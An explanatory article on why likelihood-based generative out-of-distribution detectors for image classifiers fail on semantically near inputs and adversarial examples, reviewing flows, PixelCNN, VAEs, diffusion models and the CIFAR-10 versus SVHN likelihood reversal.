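# Why generative out-of-distribution detectors miss semantically near inputs and adversarial examples

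## What do generative out-of-distribution detectors measure, and what counts as a near input?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning system is unlike the system's training data. The usual setting is an image classifier, which picks from a fixed list of labels whatever the picture shows. A food classifier that receives a selfie, for example, will still name a dish. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use that example in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, along with a driving system that should hand control to a person when it meets a scene unlike any in its training data.

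An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. A generative OOD detector scores inputs using a model of the training images and needs no labels, whereas many other detectors use a classifier's outputs or internal features. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) works in this setting, building and tuning its detector with only unlabelled ID images.

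Developers fit a generative model to the training images and choose a number that it computes for any image as the score, with a higher score meaning a stranger image. They then set a threshold, typically a value that few held-out ID images exceed. The system accepts images that score below the threshold and flags the rest. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) states this rule for its benchmark of OOD detectors.

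The idea goes back at least to Bishop, who proposed in 1994 that a classifier should refuse to predict wherever the modelled density of the training images is low, because it probably had too few examples from that region to decide reliably. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) starts from this proposal. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the decision as a hypothesis test on a single sample. The null hypothesis is that the image comes from the training distribution, and the alternative is that it comes from some other member of a large family of distributions. Developers have plenty of samples for the null but, in the unlabelled setting, none for the alternative.

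Modelling ID data alone may not be enough to detect OOD images. With known densities p for ID images and q for OOD images, the best test compares the ratio p(x)/q(x) with a threshold. When q is flat, that ratio ranks images exactly as p(x) does. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that likelihood is the optimal detector if OOD data are uniformly distributed. This is a strong condition because a uniform draw from all possible pixel settings looks like coloured static, unlike most unfamiliar images that reach a real system.

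### Four families of model

An autoregressive model treats an image as a sequence and predicts each value from the ones before it. Van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, built models of this type, among them PixelCNN, which factor the probability of an image row by row from the top left:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Within each pixel, the network predicts red first, then green given red, then blue given both. For each channel, it outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible values. The product of the probabilities it gives to the actual values, across all pixels and channels, is the exact probability the network assigns to the whole image. The detector's score is the negative logarithm of that product.

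A variational autoencoder (VAE) pairs two networks. The encoder q(z | x) turns an image x into a distribution over compact codes z, and the decoder p(x | z) turns a code back into a distribution over images. The probability of an image is then an average over every code that might have produced it, an integral that is too costly to compute. Training maximises a lower bound instead:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

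The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well from its code. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises codes whose distribution differs from a simple reference p(z), usually a Gaussian. A detector can use the bound in place of the log-likelihood, or use the reconstruction error alone. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) describes how to make the encoder more flexible by passing the code through a chain of invertible maps whose effect on the density is easy to compute.

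The same device, when it acts on the images themselves, is a normalizing flow. A flow f maps an image x invertibly to noise u = f(x) with the same number of dimensions, where u follows a simple density b. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

log p(x) = log b(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

Here J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of every output of f with respect to every input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f expands or shrinks a tiny volume around x. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) explains this factor by conservation of probability. Suppose that in one dimension f doubles lengths near x. The probability on a short interval around x then spreads over an interval twice as long in the noise, so the density at x must be twice the density at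 f(x). A flow's score therefore depends on where f maps the image in the noise and how much f stretches the space around it.

Nalisnick and colleagues note that a density p(x) gives a probability only when integrated over a region, so its value at a single image is not a probability. Pixel values are also whole numbers, so a continuous model could place arbitrarily high density on them and reach an arbitrarily high likelihood, even on test images. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) recommend preventing this by adding uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. They show that the average log-density on the noisy images then never exceeds the average log-probability of the original images under a matching discrete model. Likelihoods from flows and autoregressive models can therefore be compared.

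Diffusion models learn to remove noise. In the notation of Javid and colleagues, one first mixes a clean image x with Gaussian noise n:

xₜ = αₜx + βₜn

As t runs from 0 to 1, αₜ rises from 0 to 1 and βₜ falls from 1 to 0, so t = 0 is pure noise and t = 1 is the clean image. In the simplest version a network D receives xₜ and t, and training minimises the squared difference between its output and x. The most direct detector score repeats the exercise on a test image:

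s(x) = average over t and n of ‖D(αₜx + βₜn, t) − x‖²

Detectors that use reconstruction error assume that a model fitted to ID images will restore OOD images badly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) attributes this assumption to reconstruction methods generally, and notes that diffusion models also yield bounds on the likelihood and, in one formulation, its exact value. A low reconstruction error shows that an image was easy to denoise, which does not establish that it resembles the ID images.

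### From log-likelihood to error rates

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability or density that a generative model assigns to an input. For images, researchers usually convert it to bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

D is the number of pixel values, which for a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. A lower figure means that the image is more likely under the model. Van den Oord and colleagues interpret the figure as the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would need for each colour value. A model that gives all 256 values equal probability needs 8 bits. PixelCNN reached 3.14 bits on test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. That is about 9,650 bits for a whole image, compared with 24,576 for the uniform model.

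Small differences per dimension add up to a large difference over a whole image. A gap of 0.01 bits per dimension is about 31 bits per image, or a factor of nearly two billion in probability.

A model can also have a good average log-likelihood and still generate terrible samples. Theis and colleagues mix a good model with white noise so that 99% of the samples are noise. The mixture's log-likelihood on any image is lower than the original model's by at most the logarithm of 100, which is less than 7 bits out of several thousand.

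Models also score their training images slightly better than new images from the same collection. Glow, the flow that Nalisnick and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10, scored 3.39 bits per dimension on its training images and 3.46 on test images, where lower is better. Developers who set a threshold on training images will therefore flag more ordinary images than they intended.

Once the threshold is set, a detector has a false positive rate, which is the share of ID inputs it flags, and a detection rate, which is the share of OOD (or adversarial) inputs it flags. Suppose the score is bits per dimension, four ID images score 2.9, 3.1, 3.3 and 3.6, and four OOD images score 3.0, 3.4, 3.7 and 3.9. With a threshold of 3.5, the detector flags one ID image and two OOD images, so its false positive rate is 25% and its detection rate is 50%. Lowering the threshold to 3.2 raises these to 50% and 75%.

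AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. In the example, the OOD image has the higher score in 12 of the 16 pairs of one OOD and one ID image, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rate OOD images as more ordinary than ID images.

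A detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still make too many errors to be usable. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the toy example, catching all four OOD images requires a threshold of 3.0, which also flags three of the four ID images.

Papers differ on whether a high score means in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD). *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) uses a score that is high for ID inputs. The choice doesn't change the AUROC as long as the calculation accounts for the score's direction.

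### The test images

The same few datasets recur throughout this literature. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. There are 6,000 for each of ten categories, which *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) lists as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same image format and split but 100 categories, including apples and bottles. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits from house numbers photographed from the street. CelebA contains images of celebrities' faces. TinyImageNet, a reduced version of the large ImageNet collection, shows animals and everyday objects.

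A common protocol treats one dataset as ID and the others as OOD. Javid and colleagues do this with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA in turn, which gives twelve pairings, and add TinyImageNet for harder tests. Images that overlap between datasets need to be removed. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from TinyImageNet because they overlapped with CIFAR. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark in the first version of the project, *OpenOOD* (2022) reports removing 2,502 images showing content from CIFAR-100 classes. Without such cleaning, a detector would be penalized for correctly accepting a familiar object.

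### Near, far and adversarial

Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, usually because they show related kinds of object, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. When the training data is CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues class CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as near, and SVHN, handwritten digits, textures and scenery as far.

Papers agree more on this split than on the reasons for it. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls the near datasets near because their object categories are semantically similar to the ID ones. Stoica and colleagues describe near-OOD data as semantically different but visually similar. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a CIFAR-100 bus fits both descriptions, because buses are a new category but have much in common with trucks, and the photograph looks like those in CIFAR-10. But other inputs may fit only one description,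 and a detector that is sensitive to one kind of similarity may not detect the other.

Two other problems make results harder to generalize. Semantic difference is a matter of degree, as recent work cited in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) argues, so any line between near and far is partly a convention. And because ImageNet has a thousand diverse categories, Zhang and colleagues sorted its test sets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them instead of by semantics. Near-OOD images are therefore harder to detect on that benchmark because of how the groups were defined.

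An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong while a person sees no relevant difference. In the form that Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, review, the attacker looks for an image x′ close to x to which the classifier gives a different label. A common way to define "close" is a bound ε on every pixel value:

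|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and ε = 8 means each value may change by at most 8. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, computes whether raising or lowering each value would increase the classifier's training loss, then moves the value by ε in that direction.

In a detector-aware attack, the attacker takes into account the detector as well as the classifier. Stoica and colleagues distinguish two directions for such attacks. The attacker can disguise an OOD image so that the detector accepts it, or alter an ID image so that the detector flags it.

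### Two kinds of closeness

"Near" can mean similar in low-level image statistics, such as brightness, contrast, smoothness, texture and the correlation of adjacent pixels, or similar in semantic content, meaning what the image shows. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as orthogonal axes. One axis is semantic shift, where new categories appear, such as a bicycle that the system has no label for. The other is covariate shift, where the categories stay the same but other features change, as when a daytime system has to run at night. Four cases for a detector fitted to CIFAR-10 show how the axes combine.

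| Input | Low-level statistics | Semantic content | Usual classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| House number from SVHN | Different | Unrelated | Far-OOD |
| Photograph from CIFAR-100 | Close | New categories, many of them related | Near-OOD |
| Blurred or noisy photograph of a CIFAR-10 object | Altered | Unchanged | ID with covariate shift |
| Adversarial example made from a CIFAR-10 photograph | Close, within ε at each pixel value | Unchanged | Disputed |

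A detector that responds mainly to low-level statistics will have little basis for detecting CIFAR-100 images, and it may flag blurred photographs that the classifier handles well. Different statistics don't always lower the likelihood, however. Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, although house numbers look like an easy case for such a detector. A single score also doesn't identify which axis an input has moved along, which is Jaziri and colleagues' main criticism of existing detectors.

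Whether the blurred photograph counts as OOD depends on what the system is for. Zhang and colleagues count it as ID because a blurry dog is still a dog and the classifier should label it as one. Yang and colleagues agree for most tasks but make an exception for high-risk ones such as medical imaging, where the system should reject any input that deviates from the training distribution. Their survey usually defines OOD in terms of the distribution of labels. A generative detector has no labels and models only the distribution of images, so it measures something different from what most benchmarks test.

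The mismatch is clearer with adversarial examples. An adversarial picture of a dog still shows a dog, so by the reasoning that makes the blurry dog ID, it is also ID and should be classified correctly. Anyone who labels it OOD needs to justify that choice.

An adversarial example can be called OOD because no camera produced its pattern of changes, so the image did not come from the process that produced the training data. Yang and colleagues and Jaziri and colleagues both list adversarial changes under covariate shift. An image that is OOD by origin is not necessarily improbable, however, and whether adversarial examples lie in low-density regions is an empirical question. Changing each pixel value by at most ε can still leave a visible statistical trace. Two neighbouring values can move in opposite directions, which changes their difference by up to 2ε, a large change in a smooth patch of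 sky.

Another defence uses an alternative definition from Yang and colleagues, who describe OOD detection as detecting inputs to which the model cannot or should not generalise. An adversarial example qualifies because the classifier gets it wrong, and such errors are probably what most people who want a safety filter care about. The drawback is that whether an image is OOD then depends on the classifier, not just on the image and its source. The same image is OOD for a classifier that misclassifies it and ID for one that doesn't, and a generative detector fitted without reference to either classifier cannot distinguish the two cases. It can catch an adversarial example only if the change happens to make the image less likely, or harder to reconstruct, under its model of the training images.

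## Why does likelihood follow low-level image statistics?

Bishop's 1994 proposal to reject low-density inputs needs a good model of the density. Researchers long thought this out of reach for images, as Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues note in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (2019). By 2018 the models looked good enough, and Nalisnick and colleagues tested the proposal. They trained a Glow flow on CIFAR-10, then scored test images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers the model had never seen. The CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the SVHN images 2.389. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the SVHN images had the higher likelihood on average, by about 3,300 bits per image over 3,072 pixel values.

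The whole distribution of SVHN scores sat at higher likelihoods, so a few odd images didn't cause the reversal. The same thing happened with FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST scored the clothing at 2.958 bits per dimension and the digits at 1.833. PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders showed the reversal on both pairs of datasets. But a Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood, so the reversal ran in only one direction.

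Nalisnick and colleagues also found that stopping the training early would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. Images of a single colour had a higher likelihood than either dataset, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

### Variance, and a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

Their explanation starts from the average log-likelihood gap between another distribution q and the training distribution p\*. Expanding the model's log-density to second order around a point x₀ gives

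E_q[log p(x)] − E_p\*[log p(x)] ≈ ∇log p(x₀)ᵀ(μ_q − μ_p\*) + ½ Tr[∇²log p(x₀)(Σ_q − Σ_p\*)]

Here μ is a mean, Σ is a covariance matrix around x₀, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is zero if the two datasets have the same mean. In the second term, ∇²log p is the curvature of the log-density, which is negative in every direction near a peak. The dataset with the smaller variance then gets the higher average likelihood.

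SVHN and CIFAR-10 roughly fit this description. Their mean pixel values are similar, and SVHN has the lower variance in all three colour channels. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that for a constant-volume Glow, whose Jacobian determinant is the same for every image, the formula gives SVHN the higher likelihood whatever weights the training produces. When they trained such a flow, it did so too. They also found that moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance, raised the likelihood of both datasets.

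A standard Gaussian shows the effect in its purest form. Suppose that the model treats all 3,072 pixel values as independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its log-density is

log p(x) = −(3072/2) log 2π − ½‖x‖²

so the only property of an image that matters is its squared length ‖x‖². Training images average 3,072, which makes the last term −1,536. Images with half the standard deviation average 768, which makes it −384. They gain 1,152 nats (units of natural logarithm), or about 0.54 bits per dimension. Log-density varies between training images with a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, so practically every low-contrast image outscores practically every training image. The second-order formula gives the same 1,152 nats, with no error, because a Gaussian's log-density is exactly quadratic.

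An image whose values are all +1 or −1, arranged to outline a house number, has a squared length of 3,072, so its log-density equals the training average. Any other arrangement of these values would have the same log-density, so a detector based on this model responds to contrast but not to content.

Neighbouring pixels in real images are correlated, so a density fitted to them is more sensitive to variance in their differences than in their sums. Suppose two neighbouring values each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. Their scaled sum (x₁ + x₂)/√2 has variance 1.99, and their scaled difference (x₁ − x₂)/√2 has variance 0.01. A Gaussian log-density divides each squared coordinate by its variance, so a given departure from the mean lowers it about 200 times as much in the difference as in the sum. For an image made of 1,536 such pairs, raising the correlation to 0.995 at the same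 variance per pixel makes the image smoother and raises the log-density by about 380 nats on average. Adding independent noise of variance 0.01 to every value of the original image lowers it by about 770 nats on average, though the pixel variance rises by only 1%.

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ran a similar test on a real Glow model in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*. They added faint Gaussian noise to SVHN images, which raised the pixel variance from 0.05023 to 0.05027 (with pixel values from 0 to 1). This was still well below CIFAR-10's variance of 0.06262, but the noisy SVHN images now had lower likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 images.

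The paper gives the noise variance as 0.0064, but the before-and-after figures only make sense if 0.0064 is the standard deviation, which is about 1.6 brightness levels out of 255. Noise of that size has an entropy of roughly 2.75 bits per value, so no model could average fewer bits than that on the noisy images, however well it had learned house numbers. The 2018 Glow averaged only 2.39 bits per value on the clean images.

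Lu and colleagues conclude that differences in variance cannot explain the reversal and that a second-order expansion is too coarse for real data. The first conclusion holds for the per-channel variances used in the 2018 analysis. The second may be too strong, since the full covariance matrix also captures how neighbouring pixels differ, and the two-pixel example reacts to noise much as Glow did. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 and used its likelihood to detect SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.02. A model with only means and covariances can therefore reproduce the whole failure.

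### Backgrounds, complexity and neighbouring pixels

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the reversal to background pixels. They treat an image as a background part and a semantic part that arise independently, so its likelihood is the product of the two parts' likelihoods, and a large background can dominate it. When they trained PixelCNN++, a refinement of PixelCNN, on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for detecting MNIST digits was only 0.091. An image's log-likelihood correlated at 0.85 with its proportion of black pixels. Because an autoregressive model scores one pixel at a time, they could also map each pixel's contribution to the likelihood, and in both datasets most of it came from the black background.

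The problem also occurs outside images and convolutional networks. "Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection" reports a similar result for DNA. A recurrent network trained on sequences from known bacteria gave likelihoods that depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, a crude statistic that carries little information about the patterns specific to a class of bacteria. Its AUROC for detecting bacteria from new classes was 0.626.

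Most photographs have no blank background to count, so Serrà and colleagues propose a broader measure, complexity, which they estimate as the number of bits a lossless compressor such as PNG needs to store the image. They scored a dozen datasets with models trained on CIFAR-10. Constant-colour images had the highest likelihoods and random noise the lowest, and the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size was below −0.9 with every compressor they tried. With a correlation that strong, file size would detect OOD images about as well as the model's likelihood does.

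They also averaged random noise over blocks from 2 to 32 pixels across, and the likelihood rose as the blocks grew. They attributed this to complexity, but averaging also cuts the variance by a factor of four each time the block width doubles, so the formula from 2018 would also predict the rise. The faint noise on SVHN is a better test because it makes images harder to compress while barely changing their variance. In that test, the likelihood followed complexity.

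A correlation with file size doesn't explain how a network comes to score images this way. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, supply a mechanism for flows such as Glow and its predecessor RealNVP, which are stacks of coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of its input, a, unchanged and uses it to transform the other part, b:

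b → (b + t(a)) · exp(s(a))

A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s. The Jacobian term adds the sum of the s values to the log-likelihood, so training pushes s upwards. But a large s also magnifies whatever remains of b after the shift, and large values have low density under the Gaussian at the end of the flow. A large s therefore increases the likelihood only where −t(a) closely predicts b. In the usual checkerboard layout, a and b are alternating pixels, so predicting b means predicting pixels from their neighbours, which is easy in any smooth image, whatever it shows.

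Kirichenko and colleagues examined the layers' outputs and found that a flow trained on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of digits well, and that one trained on ImageNet did the same for celebrity faces. The scale was especially large in flat patches of one colour, which connects this mechanism to the findings on background and complexity. The mechanism also suggests why constant-volume flows fail. They have no variable scale, but a good prediction still leaves a small remainder, close to the centre of the Gaussian, where density is highest.

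They then made it harder for the layers to use neighbouring pixels. One change forced the network inside each layer through a narrow bottleneck, so that it could no longer reproduce fine local detail. With FashionMNIST as training data, this lowered the likelihood of MNIST digits below that of clothing, which stayed about the same. Masking the top or bottom half of the image at each layer worked less well, because early layers learned to encode one half of the image in the other and later layers recovered it. With CelebA as training data, SVHN still had a slightly higher likelihood than CelebA, even with the bottleneck. Local prediction probably accounts for most of the reversal in these flows, but the interventions don't show that it accounts for all of it.

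### The same ranking from different training sets

If likelihood depends mostly on how well neighbouring pixels predict each other, the choice of training images should matter little. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (Schirrmeister et al., 2020) trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and the very broad 80 Million Tiny Images. The rank correlation between the models' likelihoods was above 0.96 for every pair.

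This accounts for the one-way pattern in the 2018 results, where a Glow trained on SVHN detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.983, but a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.088. Both models assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's photographs. That ranking is correct only for the detector trained on SVHN, and in both cases it gives little evidence of what the model learned from its own training set.

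Schirrmeister and colleagues nearly reproduced Glow's likelihood ranking of images without a deep network. They took the difference between each pixel and the mean of the 3 × 3 block around it, estimated how common each difference was, and added up the logarithms of these estimates over the image. The totals had rank correlations above 0.83 with the Glow likelihoods. Likelihoods from small Glows that saw only patches of 8 × 8 pixels had even higher correlations, above 0.95.

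Their most direct test used the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves. The amplitudes record how strong each wave is, and the phases record where its peaks fall. They combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. To a person, the result looks much more like the image that supplied the phases. But its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of images sharing its amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of images sharing its phases. Likelihood therefore separates datasets poorly when their low-level statistics are similar. When Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as ID and the non-overlapping CIFAR-100 classes as OOD, PixelCNN++ likelihoods gave an AUROC of 0.49.

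The architecture matters as well as the data. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions, which process small neighbourhoods, with fully connected layers, the AUROC for MNIST against FashionMNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81. Detection improved even though the new model was a much worse density model of FashionMNIST, at 4.8 bits per dimension compared with 2.9 for the convolutional one.

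Lu and colleagues tested whether the ranking depends on training with many simple images. They took the 10% of CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest density, which are mostly cluttered and textured, and retrained three models on them alone. All three still ranked simple test images highest. They then trained the models on only the single lowest-density image. The resulting Glow had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 with the original, and iGPT, an autoregressive transformer, had 0.94 to 0.96. PixelCNN++ dropped to 0.13 and instead ranked images by their resemblance to the training image.

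Before training, iGPT and PixelCNN++ showed almost none of the ranking, but Glow's ranking already had a correlation of 0.48 with that of its trained version. So some of Glow's bias comes from its architecture, while in the other two models the bias appears only with training. Nobody has fully explained why so little data is enough to produce the ranking, and Lu and colleagues describe this as an open problem.

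Diffusion models do no better than flows on the classic pair, CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports likelihood AUROCs of 0.063 for a flow and 0.064 for a diffusion model. But with FashionMNIST as ID and Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, as OOD, the flow scored 0.085 and the diffusion model 0.952.

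Lu and colleagues found that a diffusion model's ranking of CIFAR-10 images by likelihood had a correlation of 0.89 with PixelCNN++'s ranking and 0.76 with how well the images compress as JPEGs. The diffusion model had been trained on larger images, so they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images first, which smooths them and may have affected the correlations. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) also finds higher diffusion likelihoods for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, in a model that scores an image together with its predicted label. It concludes that separating the datasets further would require reducing the influence of background pixels.

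*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) compares a model's denoising error on real images, over the course of training, with its error on artificial "clones" that share only some of the images' statistics. The errors are equal at first. The model learns means and covariances before higher-order statistics, so an early diffusion model would resemble the plain Gaussian that gave SVHN an AUROC of 0.02. Further training adds information, but evidently not enough to correct the ranking in the finished models of Kamkari and colleagues.

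Reconstruction quality also follows low-level image statistics. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet often accurately restores noised images from a texture dataset it never trained on. Presumably textures share the local regularities that help the model remove noise from ordinary photographs.

### High density where no samples fall

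A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to generate house numbers, even though it gives them such high likelihoods. The Gaussian example shows how this is possible. Its density is highest at the origin, a uniform grey image, where the log-density is 1,536 nats higher than at an average training image. But almost no samples fall near the origin. Nearly all have a length within about 2 of √3072, or 55.4, so they occupy a thin shell. Probability is density times volume, and the shell's vastly larger volume outweighs its lower density.

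The shell is an example of a typical set. For a sequence of n independent values from a distribution p with entropy H, the typical set contains the sequences for which

|−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ) − H| ≤ ε

for some small ε. In words, these are the sequences whose log-probability is close to what the distribution produces on average. For large n the set holds nearly all the probability, though it can exclude the most probable sequence. Toss a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, and the single most probable result is all heads, but a typical long run is about a quarter tails.

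Nalisnick and others have suggested that this resolves the puzzle. House numbers may have high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images and still lie outside its typical set. If so, the model may be fine, and the detector's mistake is to flag only low likelihoods when unusually high ones are suspicious too. In the Gaussian example, flagging both would catch the low-contrast images, whose length is about 27.7, but miss the house number made of +1s and −1s, which lies exactly on the shell.

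Wang and colleagues built a case in which a correct model should give OOD inputs higher likelihoods than in-distribution ones. They trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and treated its output distribution as the true one, which let them estimate the true density. To make OOD inputs, they set half of each image's latent code to zero, which moves the code towards the high-density centre of the latent space. PixelCNN++, trained on 80,000 samples from the autoencoder, gave these inputs higher likelihoods, as it should. An energy-based model separated the two groups less clearly than the true density did, although models of this kind sometimes give CIFAR-10 higher likelihoods than SVHN, as OOD detection requires. A model can therefore rank CIFAR-10 above SVHN without having an accurate density. The experiment doesn't show that real photographs have a distribution like this one.

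Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, make the role of the test data explicit. For any test distribution Q and model p, the average log-likelihood splits into two parts:

E_Q[log p(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ p) − H(Q)

The Kullback–Leibler term measures how far Q is from the model, which is what a detector needs. The entropy H(Q) measures how varied the test data are, and it is lower for simple datasets. In the Gaussian example, halving the standard deviation lowers the entropy by about 2,129 nats and raises the divergence from the model by about 977, which leaves the gain of 1,152 nats in average log-likelihood. A dataset can therefore be far from the training distribution and still receive a higher average log-likelihood than the training data if its entropy is low enough. Adding faint noise to SVHN raises its entropy, which lowers its likelihood.

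Kamkari and colleagues give a geometric explanation. They suppose that images lie close to thin surfaces in pixel space, and that simpler images lie on surfaces of lower dimension. Their toy model is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The one for ID data is wide in two directions and thin in the third, like a pancake. The one for OOD data is wide in only one direction, like a needle. If "wide" means a standard deviation of 1, "thin" means 0.001, and the needle has 1% of the probability, then the density at the needle's centre is about ten times that at the pancake's, yet only one sample in a hundred comes from the needle. In thousands of dimensions, a needle can have far higher density still, yet so little probability that no one would ever see a sample from it.

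This also explains the direction of the reversal. If a model gave very high density to data on a surface of higher dimension than the training data, that region would also have a large volume, so the model would generate such images. A model can therefore give very high density to images it doesn't generate only if they are simpler than the training data.

### Is estimation error to blame?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation. They think it implausible that the process behind CIFAR-10 would produce a house number like those in SVHN, even in an infinite sample. If it wouldn't, the true density on SVHN is zero, and any model that assigns high density there is wrong.

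A generative model can have a good test likelihood and produce convincing samples while still assigning higher probability to OOD images than to ID images. Suppose there are a million equally likely ID images and 10,000 OOD images that the true distribution never produces. If a model moves 1% of the probability from the ID images to the OOD images, spread evenly, each OOD image has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each ID image. Yet 99% of samples are still ID images, and the average log-likelihood on ID images falls by only 0.01 nats. With 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to produce the same ranking, and the average falls by about 0.0001 nats. For a CIFAR-10 image, even the larger loss would be about five millionths of a bit per dimension, too small to notice when comparing models.

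They also argue against the typical set directly. If ID and OOD images overlap, no detector can separate them perfectly, and an inaccurate model may detect better than an accurate one. To demonstrate the second point, they treated a trained Glow as the true distribution and briefly trained another Glow on its samples. The new model detected CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.96 for the true density. These consequences are awkward, but they don't show that real datasets have no overlap. A stronger objection is that the choice of typical set is arbitrary. If a coin favors heads, replacing one ordinary sequence of tosses in the set with the all-heads sequence gives a set that is just as small and slightly more probable, so the probabilities alone don't make all heads an anomaly.

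Kamkari and colleagues argue against poor fit as the explanation. Their flow also gave its own samples lower likelihoods than OOD images, so the reversal can't come from a mismatch between the model and the ID test images. This rules out a model that is bad everywhere, but not Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's imperfect model, which would do the same. Its samples are almost always ID images, each of which has a lower probability than any OOD image. The geometric account itself depends on an error of this kind, since it assumes that the true surfaces for ID and OOD images don't meet but that the model gives both a high density.

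Most of the explanations are therefore compatible. Flat backgrounds lower an image's complexity, which makes its pixels easy to predict from their neighbours. Convolutional models learn to make such predictions from almost any set of photographs, which would explain why the errors occur on smooth images in particular. Low entropy and low dimension explain how those images can get very high densities but almost no total probability. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that if ID and OOD images never overlap, a perfect model would give the OOD images an average log-likelihood of minus infinity, so poor fit must be part of the explanation.

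The underlying disagreement is over whether the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images gives house numbers any density. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath concede that they can't test their assumption about this, because nobody has access to that distribution. But the evidence from models tends to support their view. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and the flows then separated the two. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath did the same with PixelCNN++ and kept high likelihoods on the ID images. So models that fit the training data well and reject house numbers do exist, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

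Kirichenko and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood training does not by itself make a model assign low density to OOD images. For any model with bounded density and any finite list of OOD images, there is another model with exactly the same density on every training image and a density as high as you like on every image in the list. Both models score the same under maximum likelihood, because the objective depends only on the training images. The architecture and the way the optimiser searches determine which one training produces.

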